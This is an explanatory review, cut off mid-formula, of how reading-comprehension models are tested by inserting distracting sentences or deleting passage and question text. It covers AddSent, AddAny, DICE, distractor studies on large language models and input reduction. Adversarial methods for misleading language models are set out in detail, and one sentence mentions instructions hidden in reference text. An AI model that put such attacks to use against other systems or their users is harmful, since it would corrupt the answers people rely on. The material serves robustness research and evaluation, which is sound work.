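# Deleted and inserted text in tests of reading-comprehension models

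## The reading-comprehension task and four kinds of text edit

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of giving a model a passage and a question and having it return an answer that the passage supports. Researchers train models on large sets of questions with known answers and report how well they do on questions held out from training.

By 2017 the best models scored not far below humans, and researchers had begun to suspect that the models were answering questions without reading much of the text. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, give the example of a football report and the question "Who scored the farthest goal?". A model could pick the name next to the largest number and the word "goal", and ignore the rest. Test questions usually come from the same process as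 the training questions, so the shortcut works on them too.

One way to expose a shortcut is to edit the passage and see whether the model's answer changes. An insertion attack adds text chosen to mislead the model, typically a sentence that resembles the question, while leaving the correct answer the same. A deletion intervention removes the text that supports the answer and checks whether the model still gives its original answer. The two tests differ in whether text is added or removed and in whether the model should keep its original answer, and these differences are independent of each other.

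### Passage, question, answer

*Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-sentence story: "Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after work." The question is "Where does Alan go after work?" and the answer is "park".

Many of the models in this literature are extractive, meaning they answer by selecting a span, a continuous stretch of words, from the passage. If the passage is a sequence of words p₀ … pₙ, the model predicts a start position s and an end position e, and the answer is the words from pₛ through pₑ. If the words of the Alan story are numbered from zero, a model that outputs 9 and 10 has answered "nearby park". The story has only thirteen words but 91 possible spans, so picking the right one is not trivial. An extractive model cannot answer with a word that isn't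 in the passage, and it cannot decline to answer unless its designers give it that option.

The rationale is the part of the passage that human annotators marked as supporting the answer. Here it is the whole second sentence. The rationale is usually longer than the answer. Deletion interventions target the rationale.

### Exact match and F1

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defined the two scores that later work on the task adopted. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the prediction equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for words the prediction shares with a reference answer. Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

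Suppose the reference is "park" and the model selects "a nearby park". Without the article, the prediction is "nearby park", which is not "park", so EM is 0. For F1, one of the two predicted words is in the reference (precision 1/2), and the prediction covers the one reference word (recall 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3, or about 0.67.

A model that selects "office" gets 0 on both. If a second annotator had marked "a nearby park", a prediction of "a nearby park" would get 1 on both, because the score for each question is the best match with any of its reference answers. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, usually given as a percentage.

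People also lose points this way. In the original SQuAD study, human answers scored 77.0 on EM and 86.8 on F1, short of 100 mostly because annotators chose different boundaries for the same phrase ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). If a model answers "park" before a passage is edited and "nearby park" afterward, a strict comparison would count that as a change even though the answer is the same. Schlegel and colleagues therefore relax EM to count a prediction as correct if it contains the reference answer and stays under a fixed number of words.

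### Four datasets, two of them with unanswerable questions

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, holds 107,785 questions that crowd workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. In version 1.1 every question has an answer in its paragraph, at least officially. (When the dataset's makers asked further workers to answer the development and test questions, at least one of them marked 2.6% of the questions as unanswerable.)

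SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowd workers write each question so that it was relevant to the paragraph and the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. These questions make up about half of the development and test sets. The right response is to abstain, which means replying that the text does not answer the question. Abstaining scores 1 on both EM and F1, and any other reply scores 0.

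CoQA (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) consists of 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations about passages. Annotators first highlighted a rationale in the passage, then answered in free-form text. Only 1.3% of the questions are unanswerable, and the correct answer to these is the label "unknown".

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions, all of them answerable. Most require the reader to combine two Wikipedia paragraphs. The dataset also includes the sentences needed for each answer, called supporting facts, which serve as rationales. One version of the task mixes eight irrelevant paragraphs in with the two relevant ones, so the ordinary benchmark already contains some distracting text.

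These differences have influenced the research. SQuAD marks the answer but not the rationale, which is enough for researchers who want to add a sentence to the paragraph. Researchers who want to delete the evidence need to know where it is, and CoQA and HotpotQA mark it. But HotpotQA contains no examples that train a model to abstain, and CoQA contains very few.

### The operation and the required response

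Whether an edit inserts or deletes text does not determine whether the correct answer changes. In the football report, Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins then scores from 23 metres, so Daniel scored the farthest goal. Inserting one word, so that Daniel "almost" curled in her shot, changes the correct answer to Collins. Deleting the sentence about Daniel has the same effect.

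Researchers on neighbouring tasks have sorted their tests by the required response for years. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, divide their edits into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change", whichever operation produced them. Deleting "the" from "Ben ate the carrot" should not change a dialogue system's reply, but inserting a negation to turn "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee" should. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a general method for testing language models. It makes the same division between invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same, and directional expectation tests, where it should change in a specified way. Racharak (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, adapts CheckList's edits from the earlier models they were built for to large language models.

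Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of edit. The table applies each to the Alan story, with inserted text in italics.

| | Answer-preserving edit | Answer-changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after work. *Brian goes to a gym after work.* Correct answer: park | Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after work. *Last week the park closed, and Alan now goes to a café instead.* Correct answer: café |
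| Deletion | He goes to a nearby park after work. Correct answer: park | Alan works in an office. Correct answer: unknown |

An answer-changing edit can give the question a different answer, as in the café example, or leave it with none. Deleting the rationale often leaves the question without an answer, but not always. The football question, for example, still has a valid answer after the goal from 26 metres is deleted.

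The edits are less tidy than they look in the table. Deleting "Alan works in an office" leaves "He" without a referent, although the deletion was supposed to be harmless because the sentence has nothing to do with where Alan goes after work. A cooperative reader assumes that "He" is Alan, because the question is about Alan, and answers "park", but a strict reader could answer "unknown" because the text no longer mentions Alan. Changing "He" to "Alan" fixes the passage, but the test then consists of two edits.

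Insertion has a similar problem. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, put their distracting sentences at the end of the paragraph partly because a sentence in the middle might break the link between a pronoun and its noun. The reader must also be willing to let the café sentence override the one before it.

Even deleting the rationale is more complicated in practice than in the table. An extractive model cannot answer "park" if the word is no longer in the passage, so a changed prediction would tell us nothing. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore put the answer back, which leaves "Alan works in an office. park." This edit is a deletion plus a small ungrammatical insertion. Schlegel and colleagues argue that the effect of an automatic edit on the meaning of an existing passage can't be determined without checking by hand. They instead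 generated their football reports from templates, which let them control which event is modified and what the answer becomes.

### Oversensitivity and undersensitivity

Each column of the table has a different typical failure. Here, f(P, Q) is the model's prediction on passage P and question Q, y(P, Q) is the correct answer, and P′ is the edited passage.

- Oversensitivity: the prediction changes when it should not. Here y(P′, Q) = y(P, Q), but f(P′, Q) ≠ f(P, Q).
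- Undersensitivity: the prediction stays the same when it should change. Here y(P′, Q) ≠ y(P, Q), but f(P′, Q) = f(P, Q).

A model is oversensitive if it switches from "park" to "gym" when the text mentions Brian, and undersensitive if it still answers "park" when the only sentence about the park is deleted or when the café sentence is present.

The definitions compare a model's predictions with each other, so they are most informative when its original answer was correct. A model that wrongly answers "office" on the original story and repeats that answer after the deletion still counts as undersensitive under the formula. When Jia and Liang analysed the errors behind their results, they kept only the examples where the model's original answer was exactly correct.

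A model that changes its prediction after an edit is not undersensitive to that edit, but its new prediction can still be wrong. For example, after the rationale is deleted, a model might change its answer from "park" to "office". For their Should-Change edits, Niu and Bansal require only that the system's response change. CheckList's directional tests can be stricter, because the tester may specify the new label in advance.

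Researchers use these terms differently. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, use both words in the sense above and list distracting sentences among the tests of oversensitivity. Jia and Liang, who invented those distracting sentences, say explicitly that the models' problem is "overstability", not oversensitivity. Both terms can describe the same wrong answer because they refer to different comparisons. Jia and Liang compare two sentences, one that answers the question and one that merely shares words with it, such as a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and another about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. A model that treats the two alike is too stable. Welbl and colleagues compare the passage with and without the distracting sentence, and a model whose answer changes is too sensitive.

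*DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese dataset built from Baidu searches, defines the terms more narrowly still. A model is over-sensitive if it gives different answers to a question and its paraphrase, and over-stable if it is misled by a stretch of text that shares many words with the question. A score for "over-stability" in one paper may therefore measure something that another paper calls oversensitivity.

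### Opposite corners

Insertion attacks belong at the upper left of the table because they add text that should leave the answer unchanged. Deletion interventions, which remove text so that the answer should change, belong at the lower right. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) similarly contrast adversarial examples with their own test sets, in which experts make small edits that typically change the correct answer. They call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite", since an adversarial edit aims to change the model's decision without changing the correct answer.

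Insertion attacks and deletion interventions differ both in whether text is added or removed and in whether the model should keep its answer or give it up. If a model does badly on insertion attacks and well on deletion interventions, it may handle extra text worse than missing text, or it may be worse at keeping an answer than at giving one up. The two scores cannot separate these explanations, and if one score comes from SQuAD and the other from CoQA, the datasets differ too.

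The football reports allow a cleaner comparison. Each item comes in three versions: the original, one with a few words inserted, and one with the whole sentence deleted. The insertion and the deletion have the same correct answer, so only the operation differs between them. Schlegel and colleagues take the items that a model gets right in both the original and the deleted version, and compute the share of those that it also gets right with the inserted words:

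DICE = (items right in all three versions) / (items right in the original and the deleted version).

If a model gets 80 items right in both the original and deleted versions, and 20 of those right with the insertion too, its score is 0.25. Dividing by 80 excludes items that the model fails for unrelated reasons, such as having no training on questions about distances. Schlegel and colleagues tested twelve model configurations, trained on existing datasets, on 4,200 such triples, and all of them did poorly. In a typical failure, a model would answer "Collins" when Daniel's sentence is deleted, but "Daniel" when the sentence is kept and says she "almost" scores. This is undersensitivity to an insertion, which neither insertion attacks nor deletion interventions test for.

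## Adding a distracting sentence to the passage

Many of the insertion attacks in this literature descend from one that Jia and Liang built for SQuAD in 2017. They started from a general definition. An adversary is a function A that takes an example, consisting of a passage p, a question q and an answer a, and returns an altered example (p′, q′, a′). It can also take the model f as an input and fit the alteration to that model. A model's adversarial accuracy is its average score on the altered examples:

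Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Here D is the test set, the sum runs over its examples, and v is the F1 score of the model's answer. The formula is the usual test-set average with each example replaced by its altered version, so the result is directly comparable to the score on the original examples.

The formula doesn't restrict the adversary A. If A blanked out every passage, any extractive model would score zero, and we would learn nothing about the model. Jia and Liang therefore require the altered example to be valid, meaning that a human would judge a′ to be the correct answer given p′. It must also be close to the original, though they don't define a distance.

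Noise too faint to see cannot change what an image shows, so the altered image is still a valid test example. But changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The nearest equivalent to faint noise in text would be a paraphrase, which software at the time could not produce reliably. Jia and Liang therefore left the passage p unchanged and added a sentence s after it, which gives (p + s, q, a), where q is the question and a is the correct answer. This example is valid as long as s does not contradict a.

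### Four ways to choose the sentence

Their main attack, AddSent, adds a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but is about something else. One example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words with similar uses close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the program returns the original example.
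2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. Every person becomes "Jeff Dean", for instance. The real answer here is a proper noun that the software could not classify further, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
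4. Crowd workers clean up the result. Five of them each edit the sentence, and three more throw out any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible with the correct answer.

AddSent runs the model on each of the remaining versions (at most five) and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This takes only a few queries and uses only the model's answers. Step 1 keeps the example valid, since a sentence about NBC's foreign business does not answer a question about ABC's domestic business.

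AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random. It needs no access to the model, and every model faces the same sentences.

AddAny searches for any ten words that lower the model's score, whether or not they form a grammatical sentence. It starts from ten random common words and visits the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words plus every word of the question, and keeps whichever word gives the lowest expected F1. Expected F1 is the average F1 of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and gives 0.1 to an answer that shares no words with it, the expected F1 is 0.9. If a new word shifts the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the expected F1 drops to 0.7, so the search has made progress even though the model's top answer is still correct. The F1 of the top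 answer alone would stay at 1 until that answer changed, so the search could not use it to detect this progress.

AddAny makes up to six passes over the ten word positions. If the first three passes fail, it adds four new starting sequences. It stops once the model's top answer shares no words with the correct answer. The search can take thousands of queries per example, and it requires the model to output probabilities. AddCommon runs the same search but doesn't use words from the question as candidates.

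Jia and Liang ran all four attacks on the models they had used during development. These were single and ensemble versions of two neural architectures, BiDAF and Match-LSTM.

| Attack | Added text | Access to the model | Average F1, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, chosen at random | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The worst of up to five approved sentences | A few queries, answers only | 31.3 |
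| AddCommon | Ten common words | Up to thousands of queries, with probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten common or question words | Up to thousands of queries, with probabilities | 6.7 |

### What the 2017 models did

They then ran AddSent on twelve more published models. Across all sixteen, average F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the best model reached only 46.6. All sixteen models predate pre-trained language models such as BERT, so these results are historical.

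When one of the four main models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one under AddSent, the wrong answer was a span inside the added sentence 96.6% of the time. So the errors came from the added sentence's content, not from the slightly longer passage. The failures are also consistent with the models matching words between the question and the passage. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, but the added sentence can still share many other words with a long question. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble's answer stayed correct, but only 11.8% of the cases where it became wrong.

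These results would mean little if the added sentences also misled people. Jia and Liang showed the examples to three crowd workers per question and took the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

Most of the 13-point fall in human scores on AddSent comes from its scoring method, which takes the worst result over up to five versions of each item, with a separate group of workers answering each version. If each group gets one question in twenty wrong through carelessness, the chance that at least one of five groups makes a mistake on an item is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if the added sentences have no effect. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it uses a single version, so careless errors count once, as they do on the original passages. Humans lost 3.4 points on AddOneSent, while the sixteen models lost about 29. The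 workers' mistakes also looked different from the models'. When workers answered correctly on the original passage but incorrectly under AddSent, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence.

Jia and Liang read 100 of the AddSent examples that had caused the BiDAF ensemble to fail and found only one in which the added sentence was invalid. In that sentence, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which didn't change the meaning.

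AddAny's score of 6.7 is harder to interpret. Its word strings are gibberish, and Jia and Liang found no contradictions in 100 of them, but they could not test AddAny on people because the search needs too many queries. The strings are also closely fitted to one model. Those tuned against the single Match-LSTM cut its F1 to 7.6 but left the BiDAF ensemble at 60.9. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. Those targeting the same Match-LSTM left it at 27.3 and the BiDAF ensemble at 39.1. AddAny's score shows how far an extensive search can lower one model's F1, but it is weaker evidence of a flaw that models share.

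### Training on the attack

An obvious remedy is to add such sentences to the training data. Jia and Liang generated one for every training example using only steps 1 to 3, because paying crowd workers to clean up the whole training set would have cost too much. They retrained the single BiDAF model from scratch on this data. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions fell only slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1.

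AddSentMod is a slightly changed version of the attack. It places the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, against 34.3 for a model that had never seen an added sentence. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid answers from a short list of names. A high AddSent score is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on AddSent can handle distracting sentences in general.

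AddSentMod changes two things at once, so its results don't show which habit mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018) separated the two in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. Their generator, AddSentDiverse, inserts the sentence at a random point in the passage and draws the fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the same type. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on three datasets, two of which contained 20% altered examples, and tested it with the sentence at the end (AddSent), at the start, at a random point, and in the AddSentMod form. The table gives F1 scores.

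| Training data | Unaltered SQuAD | At the end | At the start | At a random point | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Models learned to depend more on where the distracting sentence appeared than on which fake answers it used. A model trained with the sentence always at the start of the passage scored 79.8 when the test put it there and 60.2 when the test put it at the end. When models trained on a fixed list of fake answers were tested with a different list, scores fell by only three or four points.

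The gains from AddSentDiverse are large and cover every version of the attack in the table. But all of those versions build the distracting sentence with swapped names and antonyms, so the results do not show how the model would handle another kind of distracting sentence. Wang and Bansal also examined the remaining errors of their best model, which had extra inputs marking synonyms and antonyms. In about a third of its errors on AddSent, the model chose a span from the added sentence. Nearly two thirds were on questions it also got wrong without that sentence.

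### Pre-trained models and multiple choice

By 2021 pre-trained models had replaced BiDAF and its contemporaries. Si, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, adapted AddSent to RACE, a multiple-choice dataset with four options per question. Their benchmark, AdvRACE, adds two sentences at random positions in each passage, each with a fake answer taken from a different wrong option. In a passage about Everett trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to fund a skateboard park, one added sentence reads "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood." If the program finds no word to replace, it inserts "not", which happened for 28.9% of the questions.

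| Model | Original accuracy (%) | With two added sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5 | 25.5 |
| XLNet | 79.9 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 62.3 |
| ALBERT | 86.0 | 69.2 |

BERT's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing among four options. Models that started out more accurate lost less, but even ALBERT lost 17 points. Professional annotators answered 50 of the altered questions with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 100% on a sample of the originals. Si and colleagues attributed the difference to ordinary misreadings of the original text. They also trained models on altered examples but, like Jia and Liang, did not trust the gains, which they attributed to quirks of the dataset.

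### Large language models

Adding text lowers large language models' scores by anywhere from zero to about 50 points, depending mostly on how well the text fits the question. A distracting sentence suggests a wrong answer, unlike a planted instruction, which tells the model to do a different task. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), for example, hides such instructions in reference text as command-like fragments.

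Older distractors that work by matching the question's wording seem to have stopped working. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tried AddDoc, a 2019 attack that adds whole paragraphs worded similarly to the question. It had been the most successful attack on models trained on HotpotQA. Llama-2-70B scored an F1 of 53.9 without the added paragraphs and 54.6 with them, and the scores of two other open models did not drop either.

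Bhuiya and colleagues' own attack copies the structure of the reasoning as well as the words. One HotpotQA question asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. A reader has to find the arena in one paragraph and its capacity in another. The researchers changed one detail, "home" to "playoff", and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs around the changed question. The first places the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the second gives that arena 4,500 seats. A reader who misses the difference between home and playoff games can combine the two paragraphs and get a wrong answer. The fake paragraphs replaced irrelevant ones already in the context, so the number of paragraphs stayed the same.

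With the added paragraphs, F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 for GPT-3.5 and from 67.7 to 53.2 for Llama-2-70B. GPT-4, which had helped write the paragraphs, lost 14 points when four were added. Before running the test, Bhuiya and colleagues inspected a sample of 100 items with changed names and all 132 items with other changes, and discarded 13 that contradicted the real paragraphs. In a user study, people had no trouble finding the correct answers.

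More recent models show even larger drops. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, took eleven existing datasets and added either a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", a misleading text that a language model wrote for the question. Two of the datasets, MuSiQue and MultihopRAG, are the closest to reading comprehension because the answers to their questions lie in several supplied passages. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

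| Model | Dataset | Nothing added | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MuSiQue | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |

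Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best scores on clean text and loses the most to hard negatives, about 50 points on each dataset. Gpt-oss-120b loses 21 points on one dataset and 5 on the other. The AdvRACE pattern, in which better models were also more robust, does not hold here. DeepSeek-R1 does worse with a random document than with a hard negative on MultihopRAG, and it isn't obvious why.

I would not take the 50 points entirely at face value without knowing how people do on the same items. A text that a language model writes to mislead may state a different answer to the question. The model being tested then has two sources that disagree, and choosing the wrong one is a different failure from overlooking that a sentence is about NBC. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the problem, which removed 2.7% of the data, but a distractor can also make the correct answer unclear.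 Jia and Liang addressed that concern with the AddOneSent score for humans, which showed that the correct answer was still clear to a reader. Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, so its scores may not describe the best current systems.

### How much irrelevant text, and of what kind

Text not written to mislead lowers scores less, but the size of the drop depends on the task. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) kept a window of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) around the answer. They then put unrelated chunks from the same dataset, none containing the answer, in front of the window until the passage reached 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's exact match fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA.

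With 200 questions per dataset, the SQuAD drop amounts to 13 questions, too few to support a firm conclusion. The HotpotQA drop is too large to be noise, but its cause is less clear. A single window around the answer may not include both paragraphs that a HotpotQA question draws on. Some of the correct answers in the short version may therefore have been guesses from the few names it contained, and guessing gets harder as more names are added.

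The topic of the added text also matters. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that related passages lowered answer quality while random ones did not, and that better search systems return more distracting passages. The second finding makes sense, because a good search system returns text on the right topic whether or not it contains the answer.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how the harm grows with the share of passages related to the question. They gave three open models one passage containing the answer and filled the rest of a context of up to 128,000 tokens with other text. Some of this filler was harmless, either a repeated sentence about green grass or random Wikipedia passages. The rest was "hard distractors". They found these by keyword search on the question, and a language model checked them for leaked answers. The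 questions came from HotpotQA and three other datasets.

Most of the loss came from the first distractors added. In one setting, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss had occurred by the time hard distractors made up 10% of the filler. If every distractor did equal harm, the figure would be 10%.

Their explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words of its input against each other when it predicts the next word. The weights add up to 1, so whatever one passage gains another loses. Let p be the share of hard distractors in the filler. If the context is long, the attention on the passage with the answer is roughly

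α(p) ≈ 1 / ((1 − p)a + pb)

where a is the total pull that the filler would have if all of it were harmless, and b the pull if all of it were hard, both relative to the answer passage. Suppose b is 55 times a, which is close to a case that Gao and colleagues plot. At p = 0.1 the denominator is 0.9a + 5.5a = 6.4a, so attention on the answer passage has already fallen to 1/6.4, or about 16% of where it started. Going from 10% hard distractors to 100% only takes it from 16% to about 2%. Accuracy need not follow attention exactly, but the curve has the right shape. It also implies that filtering out half the distractors will do little good, and in their experiments accuracy recovered substantially only when the share of hard distractors was close to zero.

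Differences in how many distractors passages already contain make it harder to compare the effect of an added sentence across datasets. A SQuAD paragraph usually has none, so one added sentence can cause most of the loss in performance that distractors could cause. In the version of HotpotQA that includes irrelevant paragraphs, one more distractor may make little difference.

### Inside the model

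Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry the interference in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They measured how added text changes the score that small open models, mostly of seven or eight billion parameters, give the correct next word. In their running example, the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so if the scores of all other words stayed the same, a drop of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth of their previous value.

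The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" raises the score for "Berlin" by 1.8. It resembles an AddSent sentence, with the same relation and a different name, which can mislead a model that is searching a passage for the answer. Here the model has no passage to search and recalls the answer from training, so the sentence about France serves as a worked example.

Kukreja and colleagues found that the irrelevant sentence about computers reduces support for "Berlin" indirectly, through a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model makes its prediction. When the sentence is present, these heads direct part of their attention to it and promote words related to computers. Support for "Berlin" falls mainly because the heads now pass on less information from the question.

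When the researchers blocked about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context, the models regained 48.5% of the accuracy they had lost to added paragraphs on HotpotQA. On PubMedQA, which asks biomedical questions about research abstracts, they regained 63.3%. The average across these and two arithmetic tasks was 57%. Someone has to specify which part of the input is context, because the method does not identify which text is relevant.

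Training can also reduce the loss. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested its base language model on factual questions, both alone and with documents that did not contain the answer. The documents lowered the model's scores by 30–40%, but by 10% after training on questions with irrelevant context. This tests recall more than reading. The model may also have learned to ignore just one familiar kind of distractor, a possibility that AddSentMod exposed in 2017.

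### Ordinary edits

Most of the added text described so far came from people who wanted to cause errors, or who at least chose it because it resembled the question. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, instead used edits by Wikipedia's editors. They replaced SQuAD passages with other versions from the articles' revision histories and kept only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the text. Sixteen models of the BERT family lost at most 3.06% of their F1 on any group of questions.

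Real failures can still occur when the average is low, and Wu and colleagues report that larger language models make some of the same errors. They compared answerable questions on which at least one model went from right to wrong with questions that every model kept getting right. The editors had left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in only 34.5% of cases in the first group, compared with 71.5% in the second. Ordinary edits thus seem to cause errors mainly when they change the answer sentence, which insertion attacks leave unchanged.

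## Deleting words from the question or hiding part of the input

Insertion attacks change only the passage. Researchers have also tested models by keeping the passage and deleting words from the question. Once enough words are gone, nobody can understand the question, and a model should at least become less confident in its answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found that models often give the same answer with the same confidence after almost the whole question is deleted.

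In the passage for one example, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answers "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question is cut to the single word "did", the model gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

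### Input reduction

The procedure behind this example is input reduction, which removes the least important words one at a time for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. A word's importance is the amount of confidence the model loses without it. Let x be the question, x₋ᵢ the question without its i-th word, y the model's original answer, and f(y | x) the probability the model gives that answer. Then the importance of word xᵢ is

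g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

If removing a word lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.30. The importance is negative if removing the word makes the model more confident.

Scoring a question of n words this way takes n extra runs of the model. Feng and colleagues used a faster approximation. The model represents each word as a vector, and the gradient measures how quickly the model's output changes as each number in that vector changes. The dot product of the vector and its gradient estimates how much the word contributes to the model's confidence. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every word, and in their experiments it led to the same words being removed as the full calculation did.

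The reduction itself is a loop:

1. Compute the importance of every remaining word.
2. Remove the word with the lowest importance.
3. Run the model on the shorter question. If it selects exactly the same span, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop, and keep the last question that produced the original answer.

This loop can stop too early, because removing the least important word may change the answer even when removing a different word would not. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which follows several partly reduced questions at once and considers more than one word for removal at each step. With L words left, the beam width is max(1, min(5, L − 3)), so it starts at five for most questions and narrows to one when four words remain.

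The useful measurements are how short the questions get and whether people can still answer them. The model's accuracy on the reduced questions is uninformative because the loop keeps only reductions that preserve the answer. With DrQA, an extractive model from before BERT, SQuAD questions shrank to 2.27 words on average. One group of crowd workers then answered the full versions of 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, and another group answered the reduced versions. Human F1 was 80.58 on the full questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones. Workers preferred the reduced question to one shortened at random to the same length only 53.7% of the time.

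### One question, word by word

A second SQuAD example shows where a reduction goes wrong. In the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The table gives the model's confidence in the start and end of its answer.

| Remaining question | Confidence in start | Confidence in end |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
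| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The model answers "Stanford University" at every step as words are deleted from the question. The first word deleted is "Broncos", the only one that identifies the team. Without it, San Jose State is as good an answer as Stanford, yet the model's confidence barely changes. Confidence drops only at the last step, when "Where" is deleted. The model seems to choose a place near the word "practiced", largely regardless of who practiced there.

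A word's importance score can also change abruptly as other words are deleted. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, removing one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A score therefore applies only to the exact wording used to measure it.

### Overconfidence and a partial remedy

Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence. Standard training pushes the model to put as much probability as possible on the reference answer, and doesn't train it to lower its confidence when a question makes no sense. Because models also tend to become more confident late in training without becoming more accurate, the researchers checked whether stopping earlier would help. They ran input reduction on versions of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data, and the early versions behaved much like the final one.

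Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on reduced questions as well as ordinary ones, using an objective with two parts:

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

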